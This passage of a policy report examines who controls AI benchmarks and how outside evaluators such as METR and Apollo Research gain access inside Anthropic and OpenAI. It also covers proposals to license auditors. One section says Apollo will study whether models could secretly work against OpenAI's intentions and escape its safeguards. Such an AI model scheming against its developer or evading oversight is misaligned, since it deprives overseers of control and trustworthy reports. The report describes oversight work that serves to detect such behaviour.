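| Test | Who controls it | Who can see the questions | Who produces the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRTE | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI chose the 500 problems, but anyone can run them | Everybody | Mostly developers, with some outside runs |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI runs it, and OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for some launches |
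| LMArena | The company LMArena | Visitors write them, and developers receive part of the data | Visitors' votes |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private sets | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, and developers whose servers process the puzzles | ARC Prize |

Epoch and ARC Prize have adopted many of the practices that made NIST's tests trustworthy. They keep questions private, run models themselves and publish corrections. They also publish scores for American models by name, which CAISI mostly does not do. They built demanding tests of mathematics and reasoning while government testers concentrated on security.

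But none of them has a public mandate. Congress can ask NIST why a test ended or who had access to its data, whereas nobody can legally compel a private owner to answer the same questions. Their funding is also less secure. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI, which got ownership of the problems in return for its support. In 2025, Meta closed Papers With Code, the index behind Koch and colleagues' study.

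FrontierMath and LMArena also lacked the equal access that FRTE gives every entrant. Epoch's later terms suggest that private owners can fix this if they choose to, but the companies that pay for benchmarks have a reason to prefer better terms for themselves.

### Auditors inside the companies

In September 2026 the debate shifted from who owns the tests to who gets access to the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and covers the companies' safety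 practices as well as their models.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, and agreed to pay for its work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had opposed such ties in an open letter, because an auditor with other business at stake has a reason to be lenient.

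METR's arrangement is much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports.

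UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, may publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On paper, METR has deeper access to Anthropic and more freedom to publish its findings than CAISI is known to have. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings.

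OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there, examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. They will look at four claims:

- Training did not reward this behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it in use inside the company.
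- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Few outside testers could investigate the first and third claims, because the evidence is in training data and internal logs.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that access to "some of the same internal resources" falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

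The rule on employees' information matters because OpenAI had dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees fear losing their jobs for talking.

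Better access doesn't solve the measurement problem either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results mean much beyond the settings evaluators tested. Seeing the training data helps an auditor explain a result, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in an untested setting.

### Licensing the auditors

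Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have an auditor, and CAISI would license auditors. According to Transformer, developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

A licence would let the government exclude auditors who lacked the skills or had conflicts of interest, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed firm, especially if the developer paid for the audit. To catch this, CAISI would have to check some audits itself, which requires the same scarce experts as testing the models. The draft would therefore reduce CAISI's workload by less than it first appears.

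The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It would use federally funded research centres as assessors. The centres would check the evidence, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. Such a centre takes no money from developers, so it could displease one without losing funding, but it would still need the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release.
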